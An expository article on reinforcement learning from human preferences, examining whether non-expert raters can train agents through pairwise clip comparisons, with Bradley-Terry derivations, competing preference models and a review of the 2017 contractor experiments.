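# Can non-expert raters judge agent behaviour without understanding the learning algorithm?

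## What a non-expert rater is asked, and how the answer trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, by giving each step a number called a reward and adjusting the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Somebody has to write the function that produces these rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but there is no obvious equivalent for a robot that scrambles an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses that example to motivate learning the reward function from human judgements. People compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and say which is better, and a reward function is fitted to their answers. This approach is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human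 Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in games, robotics, image generation and the tuning of language models.

Christiano and colleagues claimed that people who know nothing about how an agent learns can still judge its behaviour well enough to train it. The two clips in a pair generally begin in different situations, because the researchers did not assume that they could reset the environment to any state. This complicates the meaning of a rater's answer, but the researchers wrote that the algorithm still works "even when the human raters have no understanding of our algorithm".

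The instructions for the paid contractors included an example pair of clips from an Atari shooting game. In the left clip, the agent hits an enemy ship, and in the right clip, an enemy ship hits the agent. Better things happen on the left, so the contractor presses the left arrow key and moves on to the next pair. The instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw happen, even if one agent had more lives or had reached a more advanced level.

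### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts according to its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward. The second process cuts one- to two-second segments from the recorded behaviour and sends them in pairs to a rater for comparison. The third fits a reward model, a neural network that scores each step of behaviour, to the comparisons collected so far. The updated reward model then supplies the rewards for further training, which changes the agent's behaviour and produces new pairs to compare.

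Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair and compared between several hundred and several thousand pairs per task. Their answers covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. For the rest, the agent's reward came from the model alone.

The rater sees a selected sample of behaviour rather than a random one. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on differently resampled sets of comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation to picking informative pairs, and in some tasks it made the agent perform worse. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that selecting pairs only for their informativeness can also produce questions that people struggle to answer.

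### From an answer to a reward

A rater answers with a key press, but the reward model has to output numbers. A preference model links the answers to the numbers by assuming how a rater's answer depends on the two segments. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from Bradley and Terry, who in 1952 published a method for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other.

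Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score at step $t$, given what the agent observed and what it did. The sum of these scores over a segment $\sigma$ is the segment's partial return, $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$. The predicted probability that the rater prefers segment 1 is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}.$$

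The formula depends only on the difference between the sums. If segment 1 totals 3 and segment 2 totals 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a difference of 5 gives over 99%. The timing of reward within a segment has no effect, and nothing before or after the segment is counted.

Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over the database of answers. Let $p$ stand for the predicted probability that the rater prefers segment 1. One pair then contributes

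$$\ell = -\mu_1 \log p - \mu_2 \log (1 - p).$$

The label $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ gives a weight of 1 to the segment the rater chose and 0 to the other. In the example, picking segment 1 adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss, while picking segment 2 adds about 1.31. In the second case, reducing the loss raises the scores of the steps in segment 2 and lowers those in segment 1.

Raters don't say how much better one clip is than another. The size of the reward difference is inferred from how consistently they choose. If they choose one kind of clip over another 73 times in 100, the fitted difference is about 1. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a somewhat noisy rater can be more informative than a perfect one, whose answers reveal only the order of the clips. But this works only if raters make mistakes in the pattern the formula assumes, often when two clips are close in quality and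 almost never when they are far apart.

People also sometimes press the wrong key when the answer is obvious. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. The 73% in the example drops to 71%, and no prediction can rise above 95% or fall below 5%, however large the difference in reward. The adjustment matters most when a rater makes a mistake. Without it, a wrong answer on a pair with a reward difference of 10 adds about 10 to the loss, enough to outweigh dozens of ordinary answers. The adjustment limits that addition to $-\log 0.05$, or about 3. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, applied the same percentages to the labels instead of the predictions. This brought marginal gains in a test on a simulated walking robot, where a program that made deliberate mistakes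 stood in for the rater.

### Ties, and pairs the rater cannot judge

Contractors had two more keys, one for "tie" and one for "can't tell". A tie enters the database as the label $\mu = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the loss on that pair is lowest when the two partial returns are equal. The outcome might be much the same without a tie key. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters who see no difference, but must choose, choose at random, and many random choices average out to the same label. The Bradley-Terry formula still has only two outcomes, so it gives ties no separate probability. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as a significant limitation of the standard method.

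When a contractor answers "can't tell", the program drops the pair and the reward model learns nothing from it. The instructions asked contractors to use this answer sparingly, and only for clips they did not understand or found hard to evaluate. In one task, balancing a pendulum, Christiano and colleagues expected many ties, where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers, where it had swung off the side of the screen.

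Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object to discarding these pairs. They argue that a rater who declines to choose between a fast drive and a safe one has shown where two goals conflict, so they build a preference model with incomparability as a fourth possible answer. They set aside cases where the rater declines because information is incomplete or the question is ambiguous. The pendulum that has left the screen is a case of incomplete information, as are probably most of the unanswered pairs in a game with one clear aim, so their model would recover little from them.

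### Three kinds of ignorance

"Non-expert" can mean several things, and the 2017 claim covers only one of them.

A rater may not understand the learning algorithm, meaning they do not know that a program will turn each key press into scores for single steps, add up those scores, or choose the next pair based on how much three neural networks disagree.

Not knowing the task can mislead a rater in a way that not knowing the learning algorithm does not. Someone who has never seen the Atari game Q*bert will not know that the player should change the colour of as many blocks as possible, so they may prefer the clip with livelier jumping.

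A rater also does not know what happened outside the clip. If a ship explodes, the rater cannot tell whether that was the player's last life or whether the ship had just cleared the level.

Christiano and colleagues did not explain the algorithm to their contractors, but they did explain the task. Each task came with a short description and a guide to good and bad behaviour. For the one-legged robot called Hopper, the guide identified which joint counted as the centre. Contractors were to judge first by that joint's movement to the right and use its height to break ties. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because the aim is often hard to make out from short clips. They were told not to worry about events outside the clip, and to treat the agent's play as average if it was already dead when the clip began. So the claim concerns people who know what good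 play looks like but not how their answers are used, and success with such raters is not evidence about people who have never heard of the game.

### Why the algorithm might not matter to the rater, and why it might

The argument that raters need not understand the learning algorithm starts from the difference between judging behaviour and producing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, most people can recognise a backflip, but few could steer a simulated robot through one joint by joint, and it is unclear how to write a reward function for it. A rater who only evaluates outcomes also doesn't have to work out which earlier actions led to a result. The reinforcement learning algorithm handles that problem, which is called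 credit assignment. Leike and colleagues named exceptions to their assumption, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it.

Some evidence suggests that the rater's own skill does not limit the agent's. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes a 2018 experiment in which agents trained on people's running approval and disapproval ended up playing better than those people. The raters judged single actions instead of comparing clips, but in both cases people judge the behaviour and the algorithm learns from their judgements.

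The algorithm converts answers into rewards by a rule that the rater hasn't been told. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that every algorithm of this type assumes some preference model, explicitly or implicitly, and that a model that poorly describes how people choose risks producing a poor reward function. The formula above treats an answer as a judgement of the reward collected inside the clip. A rater might instead be judging how good the agent's decisions were (the segment's regret), or adding the future reward expected from the position where the clip ends to the reward inside it (the bootstrapped return). The rater would still use the same keys, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. In simulations from 2017 that Zhang and colleagues cite, several algorithms interpreted human feedback differently,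 and whether they converged depended critically on whether the feedback matched their interpretation.

The contractors of 2017 had not seen the formula, but the advice to judge only the events they saw and to disregard lives and levels fairly translated it into plain English. The guide for a robot arm that had to reach a dot also included a rule for adding up a clip: being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Raters can follow the algorithm's rule without understanding the algorithm, provided that the person who writes the instructions understands it.

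What a rater expects of the agent after training could also matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is the better choice if the trained agent will drive it perfectly and a bad choice if it will wobble, which depends partly on the learning algorithm and the amount of data. To test whether such beliefs change answers, they showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well, showed others a video of it crashing, and showed a third group no video. Everyone then compared faster and more cautious clips of the car. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (46 people in each group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from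 people who had watched no video.

It is less clear how much a rater's mistaken belief would harm the agent. Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation on a small grid with a cliff, using a program as the rater. When agents moved at random half the time, their average return was −7.36 if the program correctly assumed this and −8.45 if it assumed they had perfect control. When agents moved at random a tenth of the time, the false assumption of perfect control led to a higher average return than the true one, 3.11 against 1.47.

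### What "reliable" means

Whether non-experts judge reliably depends on what one measures, and studies of the question have measured three things.

One measure is agreement, or how often different raters give the same answer to the same pair. Agreement is easy to check because it requires no knowledge of the right answer. It is also easy to overrate, since ten people who misunderstand Q*bert in the same way will agree perfectly.

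Another is accuracy, the match between the answers and the task's true reward. In a game with a score, the correct answers can come from a synthetic oracle, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. But Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no true reward function where the only standard is subjective and possibly inconsistent taste. Kaufmann and colleagues review work by psychologists who hold that people often construct a preference while answering, so the form of the question helps to shape it.

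The last measure is the performance of the trained agent. Christiano and colleagues measured it by the true reward where they had one, and otherwise by asking a person how well the agent's behaviour fulfilled a goal stated in ordinary language. This measure matters most in the end, and it does not depend only on the accuracy of the answers. The human raters in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at those rates made little difference in most games but significantly worsened performance in one, Montezuma's Revenge. Answers that depart from the true reward can even help. In the racing game Enduro, the score counts only cars passed, but contractors tended to credit any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained on the score. Answers that fit the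 algorithm's formula more closely do not guarantee a better agent either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to compare clips by partial return, and their answers matched the formula better, but the reward functions fitted to those answers produced comparatively poor behaviour.

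## What a comparison means when the two segments start in different states

Christiano and colleagues took their query format from an earlier method in which both segments began in the same state. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had a program pick a state, run two policies from it for a short time, and ask an expert which run looked more like the behaviour the expert wanted. If both runs begin with a bicycle leaning slightly to the left, any difference between them comes from the riding or from luck. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert usually picks the run that strays less from what a target policy would have done from the same start.

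This arrangement needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and a supply of sensible states to start from. In the bicycle task, the bicycle spirals out of control from most configurations whatever the rider does, so a good policy and a bad one produce nearly the same crash. Wilson and colleagues avoided such pairs by starting the bicycle only from positions close to balance. Even a fair comparison from a shared start can be uninformative. In another task, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the two segments in a randomly chosen pair often looked alike, and the learner needed more than 500 random pairs to match what it learned from 50 well-chosen ones. The expert in these experiments was a program that knew a hand-designed target policy, not a person.

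Christiano and colleagues dropped both requirements. Many physical robots cannot be reset to a chosen state. The researchers also pointed out that in a system with many dimensions, the agent will never reach a state picked at random. Setting every pixel at random, for example, would not produce a frame from any Atari game. Without a shared start, one clip might open with a ship under fire and the other with an empty screen. A rater who prefers the second clip may be judging how the agent acted or how favourable its situation was, but presses the same key in either case.

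### Three ways to score a segment

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the impact. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because the scrape loses points, while the crash happens after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose the car that escapes.

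Their alternative is to score a segment by its regret. Let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$, the total reward expected from there on if the agent acts as well as possible. Let a segment $\sigma$ run from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ and collect partial return $R(\sigma)$. If every action has a fixed result, the regret is

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V(s_0) - \big[R(\sigma) + V(s_T)\big].$$

The first term is the most the agent could have achieved from its starting state. The bracket is what it collected plus the most it can still achieve. The difference is zero if the agent made no mistakes and positive otherwise.

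Where luck plays a part, this formula can blame a good decision for a bad outcome. Consider a single choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or costs 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. But if the agent gambles and loses, the formula gives a regret of 10.5, against 0.5 for playing safe. Knox and colleagues therefore use a second form that removes the luck. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Then

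$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Now the gamble has zero regret whether it wins or loses, and the safe option has a regret of 0.5. When results are certain, the two forms give the same regret.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return,

$$B(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + \hat V(s_T),$$

where $\hat V(s_T)$ is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come after the clip ends. The estimate may be wrong. A chess player comparing two stretches of a game would look at the final board and guess who is going to win. The bootstrapped return makes no allowance for the start, so an agent that inherits a winning position and throws half of it away can still outscore one that defends a lost position perfectly.

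An example shows how far the three scores can diverge. Take a delivery task with the basic rewards that Knox and colleagues used in an experiment, where each move gives a reward of −1 except the final move into the goal, which gives 50. A state $d$ steps from the goal is then worth $51 - d$. In segment A, the agent starts 10 steps from the goal and wanders away, ending 12 steps from it. In segment B, it starts 20 steps from the goal and heads straight towards it, ending 18 steps away.

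| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 10, then 12 | 20, then 18 |
| Value of the start state | 41 | 31 |
| Value of the end state | 39 | 33 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Regret | 41 − (−2 + 39) = 4 | 31 − (−2 + 33) = 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 + 39 = 37 | −2 + 33 = 31 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who judges by partial return picks each segment half the time. A rater who judges by regret picks B 98% of the time, because the scores differ by 4 in B's favour, while one who judges by bootstrapped return picks A more than 99% of the time, because they differ by 6 in A's favour. The last two raters usually make opposite choices, even if they want the same delivery and both understand the task perfectly. Experiments are needed to find out which score comes closest to how real people judge, but we can calculate what a learner would infer from each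 kind of rater.

### What the reward model learns from each kind of rater

The standard reward model explains every answer by the reward collected inside the segment. This is correct for raters who judge by partial return but wrong for raters who judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that this mistake can be fairly harmless.

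Regret is a sum over steps, so a model that adds up step scores can fit it exactly. The score it learns for each step is the negative of that step's regret, called the optimal advantage. In the delivery task, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, though the true reward for both is −1. If the best available action in every state scores 0, no sequence of actions can total more than 0, and an agent reaches 0 only by choosing a best action every time. Knox and colleagues use this argument to prove that the learned scores and the true reward have the same best policies.

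The learned scores are even easier to train on than the true reward. With a true reward of −1 per move, the agent cannot learn which way to go until it has found the goal, whereas the learned scores penalise a wrong turn at once. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a shaped reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this explains why the standard method works well in practice even if, as they believe, people do not judge by partial return.

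The proof requires the best action in each state to score exactly 0, and comparisons do not guarantee that. Adding the same constant to every step does not affect a comparison between equally long segments. Suppose the model assigns 1.5 to a step towards the goal and −0.5 to a step away, instead of 0 and −2. The difference is still 2, so the scores fit the answers equally well. But a step away and a step back now add up to 1, so an agent can keep accumulating reward by repeating them instead of delivering anything. Knox and colleagues identify such loops as the main danger in treating the advantage as a reward. They recommend skipping the reward step and taking the highest-scoring action in each state, because adding a constant does not change which action that is. The answers in these tests came from a program that judged by regret, so applying the results to people assumes that they judge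 similarly.

Bootstrapped answers cause a different problem. Marklund and Van Roy report that a learner that assumes partial return does not in general recover the right reward from them. The account of the mechanism that follows is a derivation from the definitions and rests on no published proof. It assumes certain results, no discounting of later rewards and a rater whose value estimates are accurate. Rearranging the formula for regret gives

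$$B(\sigma) = V(s_0) - \text{regret}(\sigma).$$

For two segments, the difference in bootstrapped return is therefore

$$B(\sigma^1) - B(\sigma^2) = \big[\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big] + \big[V(s_0^1) - V(s_0^2)\big].$$

The first bracket is what a regret-based rater would compare. The second is a bonus for the segment that started in the better state. In the example, A loses 4 points for wandering and gains 10 for starting closer to the goal, so it is 6 points ahead.

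### When the start-value term is noise and when it is bias

The effect of that bonus depends on the reward model's inputs. Suppose the inputs don't indicate how good a situation is, and good starts are no more common among well-played segments than among badly played ones. The bonus then helps the better-played segment as often as it hurts it, and the model can't link the bonus to any input, so it acts as noise.

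Noise of this kind can greatly increase the number of answers needed. Suppose one segment has 4 points less regret than another. With equal starts, the rater picks it 98% of the time. If a start-value gap of 5 points is equally likely to favour either segment, the rater picks it only 63% of the time, and the model fits a difference of about 0.55 instead of 4. The better-played segment still wins more often than not, so the correct order can be recovered with more answers. With a gap of 10 points, as in the delivery example, it wins 50.1% of the time, and distinguishing that from an even split would take several hundred thousand answers.

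In most tasks, though, the reward model's input shows the situation, such as how far the agent is from the goal or whether enemies surround the ship. The model can then fit the bonus by giving a higher score to every step taken in a good place. The start value thus becomes a bias, which more answers only reinforce.

The simplest case is a segment of one step, where the learned score equals the reward for the step plus the value of the state it leads to. When the agent is one step from the goal, the final move scores 50. Stepping back scores 48 and returning scores 49, so the round trip scores 97, and the agent can repeat it. Subtracting a constant may not fix this. With 40 subtracted from every step, finishing scores 10 and the round trip scores 17. An agent trained on these scores would keep moving back and forth near the goal instead of finishing. Longer segments weaken this incentive,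 because the model has to spread one start value over many steps.

A reward for being in good states does less harm when staying in those states is the goal, as when a robot has to stay upright or a cart has to keep a pendulum balanced. It does the most harm in tasks that end on success, because the agent can collect more reward by putting off finishing.

Bias can also arise when the reward model's inputs don't include the value of a situation but do include something correlated with it. If an agent tends to slow down near the goal, and raters favour clips that begin near the goal, the model learns to reward slowing down. An agent that learned to move slowly everywhere would then be correctly optimizing its reward model.

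The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues are weak evidence that people count reward beyond the end of the clip, although Marklund and Van Roy cite them as a sign of this. Christiano and colleagues noted that their learned reward gave credit to behaviour that high reward typically followed. But they offered this as a possible explanation for the robotics runs with 1,400 labels, which came from a synthetic oracle that counts only the reward inside the segment. A reward model can evidently learn to credit behaviour that leads to reward even from labels that ignore later reward, perhaps because the same features appear before and during high reward.

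### Matching the starts, the ends or both

When both segments begin in the same state, their start values are equal, so the bonus disappears. A regret-based rater and a bootstrapped rater with accurate estimates then give the same answers, and the standard reward model learns the same shaped reward from either. This is the theoretical argument for the queries that Wilson and colleagues used.

Even when two segments share a start, regret raters and bootstrapped raters don't become partial-return raters unless the ends also match, because both consider where a segment ends. Knox and colleagues note that regret reduces to partial return when two segments share a start and both finish in states where the task is over, provided that each action has only one possible result. The formulas give the same outcome when the segments share a start and any end state. Marklund and Van Roy point out that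 bootstrapped raters need only a shared end, since the two estimates of the future cancel. The table follows from the definitions, assuming that each action has only one possible result and that value estimates are accurate.

| The two segments share | A regret-based rater compares | A bootstrapped rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Neither start nor end | Partial return plus end value, minus start value | Partial return plus end value |
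| The start | Partial return plus end value | Partial return plus end value |
| The end | Partial return minus start value | Partial return |
| Both | Partial return | Partial return |

In a simulation, Marklund and Van Roy multiplied a rater's value estimates by two, four and eight, and the learner took much longer to recover the reward. Comparing only segments that ended in the same state helped the learner recover it faster, and the gain was largest where the value estimates were largest.

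Matching start states is easier on a small grid than in a video game. Two recorded segments of a complex game will rarely begin in exactly the same state, and some real systems cannot be reset at all. Choosing pairs that begin in similar situations would be a compromise, since a small difference in start value can distort the comparison only slightly. Another approach is to instruct the raters. The 2017 instructions told contractors not to worry about how the agent got into its situation.

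### What no number of comparisons can reveal

Even when the learning algorithm interprets a rater's answers correctly, the answers may not contain enough information. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if an unlimited set of answers generated by it, covering every possible pair of segments, always leads to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

The regret model is provably identifiable. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only segments without a mistake reach it. No other segment beats these. Together they contain every best action in every state and no other actions, which is enough to determine the best policies. The proof works whether the rater always picks the segment with less regret or only tends to.

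The partial-return model fails the same test if the rater never makes an error. The gamble described earlier is one of the paper's two counterexamples. A rater who judges by partial return ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss. This ranking is the same whether a win pays 11, when gambling is right, or 9, when gambling is wrong, so the agent can't learn from any number of these answers whether to gamble. It can learn this from a rater who judges by regret, because that rater prefers even a losing gamble to playing safe when a win pays 11, and prefers playing safe even to a winning gamble when a win pays 9.

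The other counterexample from Knox and colleagues is deterministic. Suppose an agent can leave a state by a short exit with a reward of −10, or by a longer route of two steps with a reward of −4 each. The longer route is better, with a total of −8. If its steps had a reward of −6 each, it would be worse, with a total of −12. In both cases, a rater who sees one step at a time prefers either step of the longer route to the short exit. Because the rater doesn't know what lies outside the clip, the preference data can't show which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to build a task like this for segments of any fixed length.

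Random errors can help here, because their frequency shows how large a difference is. On the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who prefers a win of 11 to the safe option chooses the wrong option about once in 60,000 answers, while one who prefers a win of 9 does so about once in 8,000. These rates distinguish the two cases in principle, but nobody collects enough answers to detect the difference, and occasional wrong key presses would hide it completely.

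No amount of rater error solves the problem of the constant that produced the endless loop. Knox and colleagues show that this problem also affects partial-return raters. In a task that gives a reward of -1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. But the agent now gets a reward of 1 per step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. The regret model avoids this problem when the learner uses it correctly, because a change to the reward that alters the best action also alters which segments contain mistakes.

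The constant matters only if the agent's behaviour can change how long an episode lasts. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, replacing the usual endings with penalties in the robotics tasks and treating each Atari game as one continuous episode. They gave a reason other than the constant: ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task. They also noted that comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, and they shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers commonly give all episodes the same length partly because of this weakness in the partial-return model. In their own grid tasks, which end when the agent succeeds or fails, the partial-return model performed catastrophically until they added a workaround.

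When segments are only one step long, partial-return answers also give no information about the right discount factor. Many tasks use this number to make later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and changing it can change the best policy, but a one-step segment has no later rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of this method, in tuning language models, treat a segment as a single step.

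These results concern unlimited data and raters who follow one model exactly. They do not show that a learner with a few thousand human answers will fail, and agents trained under the partial-return assumption have often learned well.

### What the rater has to know

Regret looks like the better basis for comparing segments, but raters need to know more to use it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can tell optimal from suboptimal segments, and that this "will be less true in domains where the human has less expertise".

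The expertise they mean is in the task, since knowing how the agent learns would not help anyone spot a bad chess move. Judging by partial return takes only a basic grasp of the task. A contractor who has played an Atari game for five minutes knows enough, because they know that being shot is bad and clearing a level is good. Judging by regret requires knowing what the best move would have been in each situation. Even an excellent player cannot work out the value of a situation if it depends on something outside the clip, such as the number of lives left.

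Marklund and Van Roy give an example of how a rater's false belief can mislead a learner. A robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and the rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. The rater therefore approves of a move to the left edge. A learner that assumes regret and has the correct layout can fit this approval only by wrongly inferring that the rater values something at the left edge.

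To fix this, they have the learner fit two functions at once, a reward for each step and a value for the state in which the segment ends. The rater's false belief should end up in the value function, which the agent can then ignore. The learner can separate the two because a segment that passes through the left edge collects only the reward there, while a segment that stops at the edge also collects the value.

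Marklund and Van Roy support this with what they call an alignment theorem, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures what the person wants over the long run. The second is that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. That imagined future can be inaccurate, but the segment's influence on it must fade with time. Under these assumptions, some pair of reward and value functions reproduces the person's choices between segments, and the reward function in every such pair ranks long-run outcomes as the person would.

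One test of this used a grid of 25 squares and two simulated raters who wanted the robot in the same corner. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the learner recovered the same reward from each set of answers. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors took in 2017, that would take 12 to 21 hours. The learner handled each rater's answers separately. No single value function would fit answers pooled from people with different beliefs.

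Marklund and Van Roy summarise which combinations of rater and learner recover the right reward from unlimited answers. For raters who judge by regret, Marklund and Van Roy assume that the agent knows how the environment really works.

| The rater judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
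| Regret | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner can handle partial-return raters because it can set all its end values to zero. In theory, it is the safest choice for someone who does not know how the raters judge, but it has to estimate a second function from the same answers. The table also shows that the reassuring result about mistaking advantage for reward depends on the raters understanding the environment.

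### Raters who judge the agent they are watching

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a paper from August 2026, look for a position between partial return and regret. They object that a rater may have no idea what the best policy would do. A rater can, however, watch a clip and guess how this particular agent will carry on. Their preference model adds up the discounted rewards of a segment's first $L-1$ steps and then adds the rater's forecast for the last step and everything after it:

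$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q(s_L, a_L).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\hat Q$ is the rater's estimate, with an error of at most $\nu$, of the reward from the policy that produced the clip. This is effectively a bootstrapped return that uses a forecast for the current agent instead of an ideal one.

The choice of forecast can matter a lot. In the delivery example, without discounting, if the agent usually takes three times as many steps as it needs, it can expect 15 points from 12 steps away and −3 from 18 steps away. The bootstrapped returns of segments A and B become 13 and −5, a gap of 18, compared with 6 for an agent that would go on to play perfectly. So a rater who expects clumsy play puts even more weight on position. Raters would expect clumsy play most often early in training, when agents are at their worst.

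The SP3O algorithm accepts segments with different starts. Instead of training a reward model, it uses the rater's answers directly to change the probability of the actions in each segment. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with accurate forecasts and segments produced by the current policy, this change is on average the same as the one obtained from whole episodes, up to a scaling factor. The start value from the derivation above still affects the answers, but only as noise. A good start raises a segment's score by the same amount whatever the agent does next, so on average it does not favour one action over another. Without a reward model, the algorithm also cannot learn the start value as a bonus for being in good states.

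The guarantee depends on how accurate the rater's forecasts are. Assmus and colleagues bound the error in estimating a policy's value, and the rater contributes $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$ to that bound. Longer segments reduce this contribution because they leave less for the rater to forecast. But raters can view fewer of them in the same time, which makes the estimate noisier. The reduction is also slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, which they used in most of their robotics tests, a segment of 5 steps leaves 96% of the rater's maximum error and a segment of 50 steps leaves 61%. The bound is useful if $\nu$ is small, but a rater with a false belief about the environment, like the one who believed in the passage through the wall, could be wrong by almost the whole value of a state.

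The experiments do not test this, because they used no human raters. In the robotics tasks, a program compared segments using the true rewards, and for the forecast it used the rewards the agent went on to earn in the same episode. The program therefore used information about what happened after the clip, which a human rater cannot see. With these ratings, SP3O beat all the competing methods at the longest episodes on each of three simulated robots, for at least one of the segment lengths tried. The best segment length rose with viewing time, as the theory predicts.

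The algorithm also needs an estimate of how strongly raters prefer one segment, so the program answered each question 50 times. Under the stated settings, a training run with episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50 would need about 4.5 million answers (900 pairs per update, 100 updates and 50 answers per pair). The 2017 contractors gave at most several thousand answers per task. Assmus and colleagues concede that their method suits only situations where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest that an AI system or a set of written rules could provide it instead of people.

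## Experiments of 2017 and 2018 that trained agents on contractors' comparisons

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, mostly from contractors who were new to the tasks and the algorithm. These comparisons were enough to train agents on most of the tasks. But this success is limited evidence about non-expert raters, because the contractors worked from detailed instructions and each result with human raters comes from a single training run.

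### Tasks, raters and yardsticks

The experiments covered eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. Each task already had a reward function, which the researchers used to measure performance but hid from the agents that learned from comparisons. They trained some agents on human comparisons, some on comparisons from a synthetic oracle, and some directly on the true reward. The gap between the human-trained and oracle-trained agents shows how much performance was lost by relying on human judgement, and the gap between the oracle-trained agents and those given the true reward shows how much was lost by learning from comparisons at all.

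| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour | 25% of the total | 500 |
| Runs averaged for each oracle result | 5 | 3 |
| Runs behind each human result | 1 | 1 |

Labelling took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

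They also made sure the agent could learn the goal only from the comparisons. They blacked out the score in every Atari game, because a reward model could have inferred the reward from the displayed points, and in Enduro they covered the speedometer too. They removed the penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, from the robots' true reward because a person watching a clip can't see them. That made the comparison with the oracle fairer to the contractors, but it also means that the robot experiments don't test how raters cope when the reward penalises something they can't see.

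### Instructions in place of an explanation

Much of the guidance for contractors made their answers fit the algorithm, whether or not the researchers intended this. Researchers who ran a crowd study in 2024 reused the guidance.

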